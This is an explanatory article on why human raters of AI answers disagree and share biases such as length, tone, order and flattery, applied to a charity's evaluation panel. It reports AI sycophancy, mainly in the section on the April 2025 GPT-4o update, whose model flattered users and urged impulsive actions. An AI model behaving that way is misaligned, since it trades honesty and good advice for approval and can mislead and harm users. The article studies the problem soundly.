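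Agreement was similar in the two formats, with a weighted kappa of 0.48 for scores and 0.43 for graded choices. But the students mostly disagreed about different items in each format. The overlap between the two sets of disputed items was 0.25, where 1 means identical sets and unrelated sets would score roughly 0.1. A student's own two verdicts on a pair, counting ties, matched only 60% of the time.

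Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that disagreement depends more on the design of the task than on the items. Their data fit that explanation, but the students in their study never repeated a task in the same format. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people matched their own earlier verdicts only 68% of the time, even though the format stayed the same. Some of the mismatch between formats in Dsouza and Kovatchev's data is therefore probably ordinary inconsistency.

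The study also replaced the students with small language models, from GPT-2 Large to Llama 3.1 8B. The items on which pairs of models disagreed overlapped by less than 0.07 with those that divided the students, so small models are a poor guide to which items will divide people. The study didn't compare one group of people with another, so it doesn't show whether the same items would divide a different group.

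If the charity's caseworkers disagree about which of two versions of a draft is better, the manager shouldn't conclude that the draft is ambiguous. Asking them again in another format probably won't settle the disagreement either. When Dsouza and Kovatchev counted separate scores for each version as extra votes, agreement on the disputed pairs rose only to about the level of chance.

### What do consistent raters disagree about?

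Raters often disagree about style. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets with several raters per pair. Setting aside ties and slight preferences, the raters disagreed on 39% of 10,000 pairs in one dataset and 24% of 12,000 in the other. Three of the researchers then read 50 disputed pairs from each dataset and recorded the likely reasons, often more than one per pair. Length was a reason in 38% and 44% of cases, and layout in 20% and 32%. The prompt had more than one sensible reading in 20% and 22%. Errors in a response were a reason in only 14% and 24%.

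The researchers inferred these reasons from the text and didn't ask the raters, who may have had other reasons. Still, a manager can settle many disputes about length and layout with a house style, without treating either side as mistaken.

Missing information also causes disagreement, and a team can do something about it. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on whether medical answers from AI models met stated criteria. Usually two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Compared with cases where nothing was uncertain, the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when the prompt left out context or was ambiguous, but no higher when the medicine itself was uncertain. For the charity, this suggests adding facts such as the tenant's age and current benefits before asking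 for a verdict. Most disagreement will remain, though, because missing information explained only about 3% of the variation.

Only 2.4% of the variation in the physicians' verdicts came from some being generally stricter than others. The physicians may still differ in professional outlook, because a doctor who is strict about emergencies and relaxed about disclaimers could pass the same share of answers as a colleague with the opposite priorities.

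### Three psychiatrists with different standards

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, make the strongest case that some disagreement comes from settled professional differences between raters. They wrote messages from fictional people with mental health problems, varying the severity of the problem and how openly the person described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 messages, giving 360 responses. Three psychiatrists practised together with the scoring guide for 90 minutes. Each then scored every response alone, without knowing which model had written it, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight qualities.

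| Quality | ICC, one rater | ICC, average of three | Mean score, A | Mean score, B | Mean score, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |
| Practical next steps | 0.274 | 0.532 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 0.435 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
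| Severity of possible harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |

Every single-rater figure is below 0.40, the usual cut-off for "poor". The psychiatrists also disagreed more on topics where mistakes could do the most damage. Their scores differed by an average of 0.598 points on responses to suicidal thoughts and 0.566 on self-harm, compared with 0.461 on ADHD. Jafari and colleagues describe suicide and self-harm as the areas of greatest disagreement, although the average difference was slightly larger, at 0.602, for responses that might reinforce hallucinations. With 36 responses in each category, the order of the highest categories could easily be due to chance. The gap between suicide and ADHD is better established, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.26 points.

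In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described different priorities. Psychiatrist A first asked whether a response could hurt someone, and mostly passed those that couldn't. Psychiatrist B wanted the person to seek help and worried that a safe but cold reply would make the person close the chat. Psychiatrist C looked for awareness of the person's culture and circumstances, and gave high marks for boundaries only when the chatbot said outright that it was an AI and not a professional.

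That last standard explains most of the disagreement about boundaries. C gave 332 of the 360 responses a score of 2, including 163 of the 170 that A scored 4. Krippendorff's alpha was −0.203. Alpha falls below zero when two scores for the same response differ more than two scores drawn at random. This happens when one rater gives nearly everything a 4 and another gives nearly everything a 2, so the negative alpha does not necessarily mean that the psychiatrists ranked the responses in opposite orders.

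The scoring guide probably increased the disagreement. It defined a 2 as "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", and a 4 as a clear statement of the chatbot's role plus a recommendation of professional care where needed. A response with no disclaimer that avoided diagnosis and recommended a doctor fitted neither definition. C seems to have scored such responses on the missing disclaimer, and A on the referral. If raters had recorded separately whether the response said it came from an AI and whether it recommended professional help, A and C might have agreed almost perfectly about what each response contained. They would still have disagreed about whether a chatbot must say it is an AI, which is a matter of professional judgement.

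The harm scores fit the interviews less well. C gave the highest scores, which indicated the least harm, since the scoring guide defined 5 as "no foreseeable harm". Yet Jafari and colleagues say that C saw the most potential for harm, and treat this as part of a consistently strict outlook. Either C thought the responses were inadequate but safe, or C used the scale the wrong way round. A few planted items, such as an obviously dangerous reply, would have shown which.

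### Could more training have made them agree?

Jafari and colleagues doubt that longer discussion would have resolved the disagreement, for three reasons. The psychiatrists had already practised together, and more discussion might have produced conformity instead of independent judgement. The interviews revealed different clinical philosophies, not confusion about the task. And as B put it, "There's no blood test for a good response", so there is no correct answer for discussion to uncover.

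The study supports the narrower conclusion that 90 minutes of practice with this scoring guide was not enough for these three psychiatrists. It didn't compare shorter with longer training, or this guide with a clearer one. Only one psychiatrist held each outlook, so the study can't separate the effect of a school of thought from one person's habits. Nobody scored the same response twice, so some of the disagreement may come from individual raters being inconsistent. The interviews took place after the scoring and included questions about why ratings had differed, but people can give a coherent reason for a judgement they would not repeat. The paper acknowledges the lack of repeat scoring and says that better calibration might still reduce some of the differences.

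A study of a similar subject found much closer agreement. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, tested VERA-MH, an automated check of how safely chatbots respond to people at risk of suicide. Six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations, three per conversation. The chatbots were GPT-4o, GPT-5.0 and Gemini 3 Pro, and other language models played the users. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77, with a 95% interval from 0.71 to 0.82. The closest equivalent for the psychiatrists, alpha across all eight qualities, was 0.147.

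The clinicians completed a form with 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot had asked directly about suicidal thoughts, instead of giving an overall rating from 1 to 5. Their answers determined whether the chatbot's behaviour on each of five aspects of safety counted as "best practice", "suboptimal", "high potential for harm" or not applicable. The clinicians trained on the form beforehand, and the researchers gave them general feedback after every 30 conversations. Alpha was 0.81 after the first 30 conversations, 0.78 after 60 and 0.77 after all 90, so the feedback didn't raise agreement, though it may have stopped it from falling further.

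The difference in agreement between 0.15 and 0.77 can't be attributed to the better form alone, because almost everything else differed too. All six clinicians worked for one company, Spring Health, and may have shared its habits and rules about risk, whereas Jafari and colleagues deliberately chose psychiatrists who differed from one another. The clinicians read whole conversations with users who ranged from no risk to immediate risk, while the psychiatrists read single replies. An alpha for unordered categories also isn't quite comparable with one for scores.

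The most important difference is that the VERA-MH form came with rules that settled the questions on which the psychiatrists disagreed. Under those rules, a chatbot that fails to disclose that it is an AI is "suboptimal". A and C could both have applied that rule, whatever they thought of it. The clinicians' agreement therefore shows that trained people can apply a shared standard to conversations about suicide, but not that they would have chosen the same standard.

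Even with the form, the three clinicians were unanimous on only 75% of ratings. The most common disagreement between two clinicians was "best practice" versus "high potential for harm", which made up 63 of 229 disagreements. This is partly because the most serious fault decides the rating, so two clinicians who differ on a single item can give ratings at opposite ends of the scale.

### Clearer criteria and discussion

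The charity's obvious first step is to replace "Which is better?" with narrower questions. Caseworkers can check whether the deadline is right, whether the answer says what to do today and whether it omits an exception that applies to this client. If they disagree about the deadline, somebody can look it up. If they agree on all three points and still prefer different answers, the manager knows they are weighing the points differently.

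More detailed rating criteria don't always produce better ratings. The lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study were worse at telling good answers from poor ones when they scored answers against a rubric than when they chose between two. A checklist can make raters agree by directing them to things that are easy to check and away from things that matter more, so it makes sense to also ask them which answer they prefer overall.

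Raters can agree much more often after discussion. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) cites an earlier study in which researchers compared summaries of Reddit posts. Working alone, they agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest. After discussing the comparisons, they agreed on about 95%. Some had presumably missed something that a colleague pointed out, but others may just have deferred to a more confident colleague, and the agreement rate doesn't distinguish between these cases.

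The charity can guard against this by having caseworkers rate alone first and keeping those ratings. The caseworkers can then discuss their disagreements, write down any rule they settle on, and rate some new questions alone. New questions are needed because agreement on the ones they have just discussed proves very little. If agreement is higher on the new questions than it was in the first ratings, the rule has helped.

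### Majority votes, averages and separate results

A majority vote works well against carelessness, since three people rarely make the same mistake. In the Reddit data, taking the majority of three raters increased agreement from 72% to 77%. Majority voting works badly when raters belong to groups with different standards. On a panel of three appeals caseworkers and two phone caseworkers, the appeals staff win every question on which the groups divide, so the manager decides those questions by choosing who is on the panel.

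Averaging can produce a compromise score that reflects no rater's judgement. When A gave a response 4 for boundaries and C gave it 2, the average was 3. In the scoring guide, a 3 meant that the response had a partial disclaimer and was slightly too directive, which neither psychiatrist had said. Jafari and colleagues object to averages for this reason. Averages are still useful when raters apply the same standard with different amounts of error. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised the overall ICC from 0.269 to 0.525, but it helped least for boundaries, where their standards differed.

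The alternative is to keep the groups separate. In the charity's second test, the five caseworkers preferred the revision in 28, 26, 24, 20 and 18 of the 40 pairs. Suppose the two highest figures came from the phone staff. The revision's win rate would then be 67.5% among phone staff and 52% among appeals staff, and the overall 58% would describe neither group. With only five people, the two phone caseworkers would have the two highest figures by chance one time in ten, so the gap is a reason to ask them why but not yet a finding. If the difference is real, the charity could use the revision on the phone line and keep the current version for appeals.

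Jafari and colleagues point out that a general chatbot can't choose so easily, because it doesn't know whether the next user is curious or in crisis. They suggest treating expert disagreement about a type of response as a warning, so that the system can act more cautiously or pass the conversation to a person. The charity could do the same by sending any draft on a disputed topic to a supervisor.

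Combined labels hide disagreement most during training. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested them on 500 new pairs of answers. A model trained on combined scores predicted an average gap of 1.57 points between the two answers when raters had agreed on the winner, and 1.22 when they had disagreed. An assistant trained with such a model would learn to favour one answer in a disputed pair almost as strongly as an answer that everyone prefers. Training on every rater's label instead made the predictions less extreme but didn't solve the problem.

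Zhang and colleagues found that a reward model was better at distinguishing disputed pairs from agreed ones when it predicted a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. The improvement was 0.16 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Learning such ranges takes far more ratings than five caseworkers can provide, but a small team can get some of the benefit by recording who gave each rating and by leaving pairs out of training when raters disagree because they apply two different, defensible standards.

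An early experiment suggests that training only on pairs where everyone agrees is too strict. Gooding and Mansoor trained four reward models with 13 billion parameters, each on 2,000 comparisons of summaries written by models similar to GPT-3. The model trained on a mixture of agreement levels predicted people's choices best, ahead of the one trained on the comparisons with the highest agreement. The one trained on the lowest agreement was clearly the worst. Gooding and Mansoor explain that people agree most when one summary is obviously bad, so a model trained only on those pairs learns only obvious distinctions. However, the high-agreement model tracked factual consistency better than the mixed one.

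Newer work complicates this 2023 result. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, clearly contrasting pairs helped most when pairs were scarce, although the labels came from another model and so contained no human disagreement. Together, the two results suggest that a small team should first collect plenty of clearly contrasting pairs, then add close ones where its experts can explain the choice.

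### Should one expert decide?

Hamel Husain, who advises companies on testing AI products, thinks that most small teams should avoid these complications. In *How many people should annotate my LLM outputs?* (hamel.dev, 2025), he recommends that small and medium-sized companies appoint one expert in the field, such as a psychologist for a mental health chatbot or a lawyer for a contract analysis tool, as a "benevolent dictator". This person can listen to colleagues but has the final say on quality, which removes conflicting labels and keeps the project moving. Husain suggests that if a team feels it needs five experts to judge one conversation, the product's scope may be too broad.

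He makes an exception for larger organisations and for products that cover several fields or cultures, where a team may need several raters and should measure their agreement. Even then, he thinks one expert is often enough. He bases this advice on practice and offers no experiment to support it.

There is a good argument for relying on a single expert, because disagreements about standards don't go away when more people vote. Somebody has to decide, for example, whether a chatbot must say that it is an AI, and averaging the votes produces a result without anyone deciding what the standard should be. In Coyne's terms, a single expert can stand in for the designers. One person's labels also give an assistant a more coherent style to learn from, provided that person is consistent.

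The strongest argument against using one rater is that the team can't tell from the scores whether an equally qualified colleague would rate the same responses very differently. A company that appointed only psychiatrist A would have recorded an average of 3.82 out of 5 for boundaries and probably been satisfied, while one that appointed only C would have recorded 2.13 and started again. C's boundaries scores would also have been almost useless for training, because C gave nearly every response the same score.

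A single expert can also be wrong about facts. If the expert hasn't heard about the new appeal deadline, there is no colleague's dissenting vote to expose the mistake. A whole panel can share the same gap, but this is less likely. Having the authority to set the charity's standard also doesn't make the expert a good guide to what other caseworkers or tenants would prefer.

Most of these problems arise because the expert works alone rather than because the expert has the final say. The charity could have two or three caseworkers, including at least one from each team, independently rate a sample of perhaps 20 questions. The expert would then review every disagreement, check any disputed facts, choose a standard where the caseworkers use different ones, and record the reason each time. After that, the expert could rate the remaining questions alone, with some of them repeated. If a new kind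 of question came up, such as the first cases under a changed benefit rule, the caseworkers would rate another sample.

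## Which biases can a whole panel share?

Checking one expert against two or three caseworkers only exposes mistakes that they don't all make. If every rater scores long or flattering answers too highly, nobody dissents. One can write a rating as the sum of four parts:

rating = quality + shared bias + personal bias + error

Shared bias pushes every rater's score for an answer in the same direction, for reasons unrelated to the answer's quality. Personal bias is one rater's lasting taste, and error is the part of a score that would change if the same rater judged the answer again. Averaging several raters' scores reduces personal bias and error but not shared bias, as with the appeal deadline that all five caseworkers missed.

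Suppose an answer deserves 60 out of 100, but all the caseworkers add about 8 points because it is long. Their individual scores scatter around 68 with a standard deviation of 17. Averaging more scores reduces the standard deviation, to about 8 with five caseworkers and about 4 with 20, but the average still centres on 68 instead of 60.

Shared bias also makes raters agree more. Suppose that, across many answers, quality contributes 100 to the variance in ratings, personal bias 100 and error 200. In a second panel, a shared taste for long answers adds another 100, and length is unrelated to quality. The table compares the two panels.

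| Raters | Reliability, no shared bias | Correlation with quality, no shared bias | Reliability, shared bias | Correlation with quality, shared bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| 20 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

The biased panel looks more reliable at any finite size, but its scores correlate less strongly with quality. Adding more similar raters would never raise that correlation above 0.71.

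A taste that one group of similar raters shares may be absent from another group. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compared several public sets of ratings and found that voters on general chatbot comparison sites did not seem to prefer politer responses, while raters in the other sets did. A team can therefore reduce some shared biases by recruiting different people, but to reduce others it has to change what the raters see.

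### Length and formatting

Readers can't observe quality directly, so they infer it from signs such as length, which often reflects thorough work. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) measured the effect in PRISM, using 29,347 responses by 21 models from 2023 or earlier, rated by 1,396 people. Among answers to the same prompt, one a standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher on the 100-point scale. A similar increase in lists and headings added 1.93 points. People also tended to see longer answers as more factual, but the density of numbers and names, a rough measure of how much information an answer contains, had almost no association with how factual it seemed.

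Those figures are correlations, and longer answers may also have been better. Yang and colleagues came closer to isolating length with 300 of the pairs. They kept the better answer in each pair and had Claude Opus 4.6 write a new version of the weaker one. If the weaker answer had been 400 words shorter than the better one, they aimed for a new version 400 words longer than it. When 12 of their lawyers judged the pairs again, the better answer's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

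A simple model splits the original advantage in two. Let L be the help that the better answer got from being longer, and Q everything else in its favour. If being shorter hurts it as much as being longer helped, then

before: 50 + Q + L = 70.3

after: 50 + Q − L = 43.7

This gives L = 13.3 points and Q = 7.0 points, so at equal length the better answer would have won about 57% of the time. Yang and colleagues don't attribute all 13.3 points to bias. Good legal work often covers exceptions and competing readings, which takes more words, and the longer rewrites may have contained more useful analysis.

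In the original comparisons, the size of the gap in length between the two answers made little difference. Lawyers chose the better answer 64.0% of the time when the gap was smallest and 65.7% when it was largest. They may have noticed which answer was longer more than how much longer it was. If so, the charity's new version might keep its advantage even after being shortened, as long as it was still longer than the old one.

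The simplest remedy is to give both versions the same word limit and layout. If the ratings already exist, the manager can separate the questions where the new version was longer from those where it was shorter. Suppose the new version was longer on 40 of the first 60 questions and won 68% of those comparisons, but won only 44% on the other 20. Combined, these results give the 60% the manager first saw. Giving the two groups equal weight lowers it to 56%. That figure is rough, because 20 questions is a small sample and they may differ from the rest in other ways.

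Correcting for length can also do harm. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports earlier work in which two methods made reward models less sensitive to length, but also made the models worse at predicting people's choices overall. The models' failure rate more than doubled on prompts where people preferred the longer response. The paper also warns that correcting one bias can lead training to introduce another, so a charity that trains its assistant to be brief should check that the assistant hasn't become overconfident instead.

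### Order and delivery

Raters may favour the answer they read last, because it is fresh in their minds, or the one they read first, because they judge the others against it. Broukhim and colleagues' participants slightly preferred the second answer, while those in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback* (2025), a small study, gave the first of two robots a higher average rating (3.86 compared with 3.35). Because the effect can go either way, a team can't correct for order by subtracting a standard amount.

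If the software varies which version appears on the left, a caseworker's preference for one side adds error that mostly averages out. With only 40 questions, it is safer to put each version on the left exactly 20 times for each caseworker than to leave the placement to chance.

*Towards Unified Evaluation of Prompt Enhancers for Video Generation* (2026) went further by labelling the candidates A and B, randomising their sides, and excluding every expert who significantly favoured one side. A caseworker who picked the left-hand answer in 27 of 40 pairs would fail such a test at the usual 5% level. But excluding that person would remove a fifth of the charity's ratings, and the habit doesn't favour either version when the sides are balanced.

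The charity could instead keep everyone and estimate the effect. As *DIAL* (2026) notes, the Bradley-Terry model can include a term for display order:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B + δ)

Here δ is the advantage of coming first, and its sign reverses when A comes second. If the first of two equally good answers wins 55% of the time, δ is 0.2.

Whether an answer appears gradually or all at once can affect votes far more than its position does. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, studied compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. When a model had already answered the same opening prompt, the site randomly either generated a new answer, which appeared gradually as the model wrote it, or showed a stored answer almost at once. This let the researchers compare votes for 265 texts that were each shown both ways. Leaving out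 ties, the same text won 57% of votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared at once.

Voters called the instant copies less complete, more superficial and more often incorrect, although the words were identical. Asking them for their reasons would not have revealed the bias. The charity could easily create this problem by showing saved answers from the old version beside live ones from the new. It should save both sets beforehand and display them the same way.

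### Confident tone

A reader who can't check an answer may take a confident tone as evidence that the writer knows the subject. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites several studies in which confident wording raised people's trust even in wrong answers. Recent research covers trust and confidence more than preference, so the size of the effect on a panel's choices is uncertain.

*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) indicates how strong the effect on confidence can be. Its 1,364 participants answered questions, and some then saw a language model's answer and its stated confidence. In that group, accuracy rose from 62.4% to 69.9%, while people's confidence in their own answers rose about twice as much, from 68.5% to 84.5%. Some of the increase in confidence probably came from seeing the answer itself, so it doesn't measure the effect of tone alone.

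Tone is a particular problem when a panel compares AI drafts with human ones. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), human advisers used hedging words such as "might" about 40% more often than the language models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3. Caseworkers who compare the assistant's drafts with a colleague's letters may partly be judging how certain each one sounds.

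The charity can have caseworkers look up the rule before they choose, so that they rely less on tone. This is better than removing every hedge, because "You may qualify" is the right wording if the answer depends on savings that the tenant hasn't mentioned. The charity can also test its panel on ten answers, using a method from *Critical or Compliant?*, which changed only words such as "possibly" and "definitely" and left the rest of the explanation alone. If the caseworkers' choices change with those words, tone is influencing them.

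### Flattery and agreement

People tend to like sycophantic assistants, which flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy or good advice. In the two experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality than responses that did not side with them. They also trusted the sycophantic model more.

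People seem to prefer sycophantic AI partly because they feel understood by it. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then chose one to continue with. They chose the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected from an even split. People who chose it were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

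But more flattery doesn't always earn higher ratings. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people discussed topics with an ordinary assistant, an "objective" one or one of two sycophantic ones. The ordinary assistant had the highest average satisfaction, 4.41, and the objective one scored 3.76. Raters penalised withheld support more clearly than they rewarded added praise. *HumT DumT* (2025) also found that people preferred responses with slightly less human-like language, so raters won't reliably favour a chatty, personal style.

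In most of these studies, people rated replies addressed to them. The charity's caseworkers rate answers to tenants, so flattery aimed at a tenant may not affect them. They are more at risk when they wrote the question themselves. A caseworker who writes "She should get the higher rate, shouldn't she?" may prefer the draft that says yes. The remedy is to include questions that contain a mistaken assumption, have caseworkers who didn't write those questions rate the answers, and record separately whether each answer corrects the mistake.

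### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a released product involved feedback from a huge number of people. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company also said that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. An earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the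 company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

This feedback came from ChatGPT's users, who numbered 500 million each week, rather than from a panel. With so many clicks, personal biases and errors would have largely averaged out, but a shared liking for agreement would have remained. OpenAI also made other changes, including new ways of using memory and fresher data. It did not separate their effects from that of the clicks, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the sycophancy the clicks caused.

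The update passed OpenAI's automated tests, and the small share of users who tried it before launch seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no test before release specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' response over the testers' doubts, and later called that the wrong decision.

A few people who knew how the model should behave noticed something that the users' preferences didn't show. Testers presumably have doubts about some harmless updates too, so a vague objection isn't enough to reject a version. But if one caseworker says that the new drafts feel "too eager to please", the manager should write ten questions that test for this before counting the votes.

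### Who is on the panel, and what they know

Recruitment can create shared biases before anyone has read an answer. Colleagues may not want to criticise a friend's project. People who volunteer to test an AI tool probably like such tools more than others do. Their enthusiasm mostly cancels out when they compare two versions of the same assistant, but it can inflate their scores when they judge whether it is fit for use. The developer who rewrote the instructions knows which faults they were meant to fix, and will notice those improvements first. A caseworker who has heard that the revision is "friendlier" may do the same.

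Keough (2026) openly reports several of these problems in the panel used for *The Granularity Gap*. The study used an AI judge to score 8,830 responses from eight Gemini models for sycophancy. As a check, five people gave a total of 236 ratings to 73 of the responses. Keough and three members of his family were among the five. The raters didn't know which model had written each response, but they were not blind to the study's hypothesis. Keough therefore treats their ratings as a consistency check and not as independent evidence.

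An earlier version of the paper reported a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71 and concluded that the raters had a well-defined idea of sycophancy. Keough has withdrawn that figure because he could not reproduce it. It seems to have come from an early draft in which three raters judged 18 responses and he left out a fourth rater who agreed with nobody. The average kappa between pairs of raters is now 0.58 for whether a response was sycophantic, or 0.52 if a pair with an undefined kappa is counted as zero. The average is only 0.21 for how sycophantic a response was on a scale of 1 to 5.

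Even the original 0.71 would not have shown that the raters were independent, since relatives who have heard the same explanation of sycophancy may agree because of it. The five seem to have shared one unusual reading of the task. When they thought a response refused the user's request, they also tended to score it as less sycophantic. The correlation between the two judgements was 0.71 for the panel and 0.07 for the AI judge on the same responses. Keough found this difference only by comparing the panel with another kind of rater. It might reflect the panel's lack of independence, its lack of training or a reasonable view of what flattery is, but the data can't show which.

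A small charity can't always find strangers who know the benefit rules, but it should keep the developer off the panel and include at least one rater from another office. The manager should describe the task neutrally, without saying what has changed or which version is new. If every new draft begins with the heading "What to do today", raters can recognise the new version even without its name, so the charity should also remove such clues or give both versions the same heading.

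Afterwards, the manager can ask the caseworkers to guess which answers came from the new version and what they based their guesses on. Correct guesses don't prove that the blinding failed, because people may assume that the better answer is the new one. If several caseworkers name the same heading, the blinding probably did fail. The report of the results should also describe how the raters are connected to the project, as Keough's does.

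### When a shared taste is a legitimate preference

Raters can share a taste because it reflects something they want. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou, 2025) used GPT-4o to infer the reasons for 18,319 choices between chatbot answers. The most common were clarity (48% of choices), thoroughness (39%), accuracy (29%) and concision (15%), and the reasons varied by topic. Most of these would be good reasons to prefer one benefit explanation to another. But GPT-4o's reasons were guesses based on the text, and *Worth the Wait?* shows that even the reasons voters give for their own choices can be wrong.

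People's behaviour is better evidence of what they want. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, people who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings, and those who had asked for longer answers gave it more. So at least part of the effect of length reflects what each person wants from an answer.

Whether a shared taste is a bias depends on whether raters want a feature for its own sake or take it as a sign of something else. A caseworker who likes headings because they help her find the deadline while a caller waits has a legitimate preference. If she likes them because they look professional, and therefore assumes the deadline is right, they are biasing her judgement of accuracy. It also depends on what the ratings are used to show. A liking for long answers is legitimate evidence of what caseworkers prefer, but it biases a claim that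 tenants get better advice unless the extra length helps them.

The charity could test this by padding ten answers with sentences that repeat earlier points. If the caseworkers prefer the padded copies, length alone is affecting their choices. The manager could then show them the result and ask which copy they would send to a tenant. If some caseworkers still choose the padded copy after learning what was added, they have a preference rather than a bias, and the manager can ask what they think the repetition does for the tenant.

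## Are preferred answers better answers, and would other people prefer them?

A panel can pass every check for bias and still prefer the wrong answers, and more ratings from the same five people wouldn't reveal this. The manager needs tests that bring in something from outside the panel:

| Question | Test for the charity |
|---|---|
| Do the items cover the real work? | Sort a random sample of last month's questions by topic and compare the mix with the 60 test questions |
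| Do the ratings track an outside standard? | Have someone who hasn't seen the ratings check the answers against the regulations |
| Do the ratings measure the intended quality? | Put a known error into copies of good answers and see whether the panel rejects the copies |
| Do the ratings hold for people outside the panel? | Have caseworkers from another office, and some tenants, judge the same pairs |

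### Do the items cover the real work?

Suppose only 10 of the 60 test questions are about appeals, and the new version wins 35% of those comparisons and 65% of the rest. Its overall win rate on the test is 60%. If appeals make up 40% of clients' real questions, its win rate on those questions is 0.4 × 35% + 0.6 × 65%, or 53%.

Results can vary widely between topics. Sevgi, Antaki and colleagues (2025), in *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology*, tested AMIE, a medical system based on Google's Gemini, on 100 written eye cases. Its first diagnosis was right in 83% of cases. It got every cornea and neuro-ophthalmology case right, but only half of the tumour and pathology cases. The researchers chose the cases from an exam syllabus and textbooks for their educational value, so the 83% may not apply to a clinic with a different mix of patients.

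A random sample of real questions will contain few of the rare but dangerous ones, such as a question from a tenant whose eviction is tomorrow. The charity should add some of these deliberately and report their results separately, so that they don't distort the overall figure.

### Do ratings track an outside standard?

In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) compared expert judgement with an outside standard, meaning a verdict that the raters had no part in. They turned 120 recent management papers into short pitches that gave the research question and theory but left out the methods, results, authors and journal. Forty-eight journal editors and editorial board members each sorted eight pitches into four tiers of quality. The researchers counted a rating as correct if it matched the tier of the journal that had published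 the paper. Each tier had 30 pitches, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

The experts averaged 36.2% accuracy. Their majority vote was right on 41.6% of the pitches without a tie. Across all 120 pitches, the vote was right on 37, wrong on 52 and tied on 31. A panel of 174 junior researchers did no better, even with about 21 ratings per pitch instead of three. Its majority vote was right on 40.8% of the 103 pitches without a tie.

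The best model scored 59.2% on all 120 pitches. It was a version of Qwen3-4B that the researchers had trained on 4,479 other pitches and their journal tiers. Eleven leading general models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 31.1% without such training.

These results don't show that the small model judges quality better than the editors do. Journals choose papers partly for their methods and results, which nobody in the test could see. The researchers had also trained the model, but not the experts, on the standard they used for scoring. An editor who thinks the top journals publish the wrong papers would score badly even if they were right. Gong and colleagues call journal tier a proxy for quality. The scoring gave no credit for placing a pitch one tier too high or too low, and the experts agreed much more on the rough order of the pitches than on their exact tiers.

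Career stage, confidence and familiarity with the topic did not predict which experts in the study would be accurate. A team choosing a panel therefore has to test raters on items with known answers to find the best ones.

The charity has a better standard than journal tier, because the regulations set the deadline. Someone can mark every answer right or wrong, then look at the pairs where exactly one answer is right. If there are 12 such pairs, the five caseworkers cast 60 votes on them. The panel's preferences are a good guide to accuracy if 57 of those votes went to the right answer, but hardly better than chance if only 33 did, whatever the overall win rate.

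### Do they measure the intended quality?

Two similar questions can measure different things. In *Consumer Attitudes Towards AI in Digital Health* (2026), 275 people in Australia compared an AI summary of a medical consultation with a human one, and about 71% said the AI summary captured the key issues better. But people used different, sometimes competing, criteria to decide which summary captured the issues and which they would rather receive.

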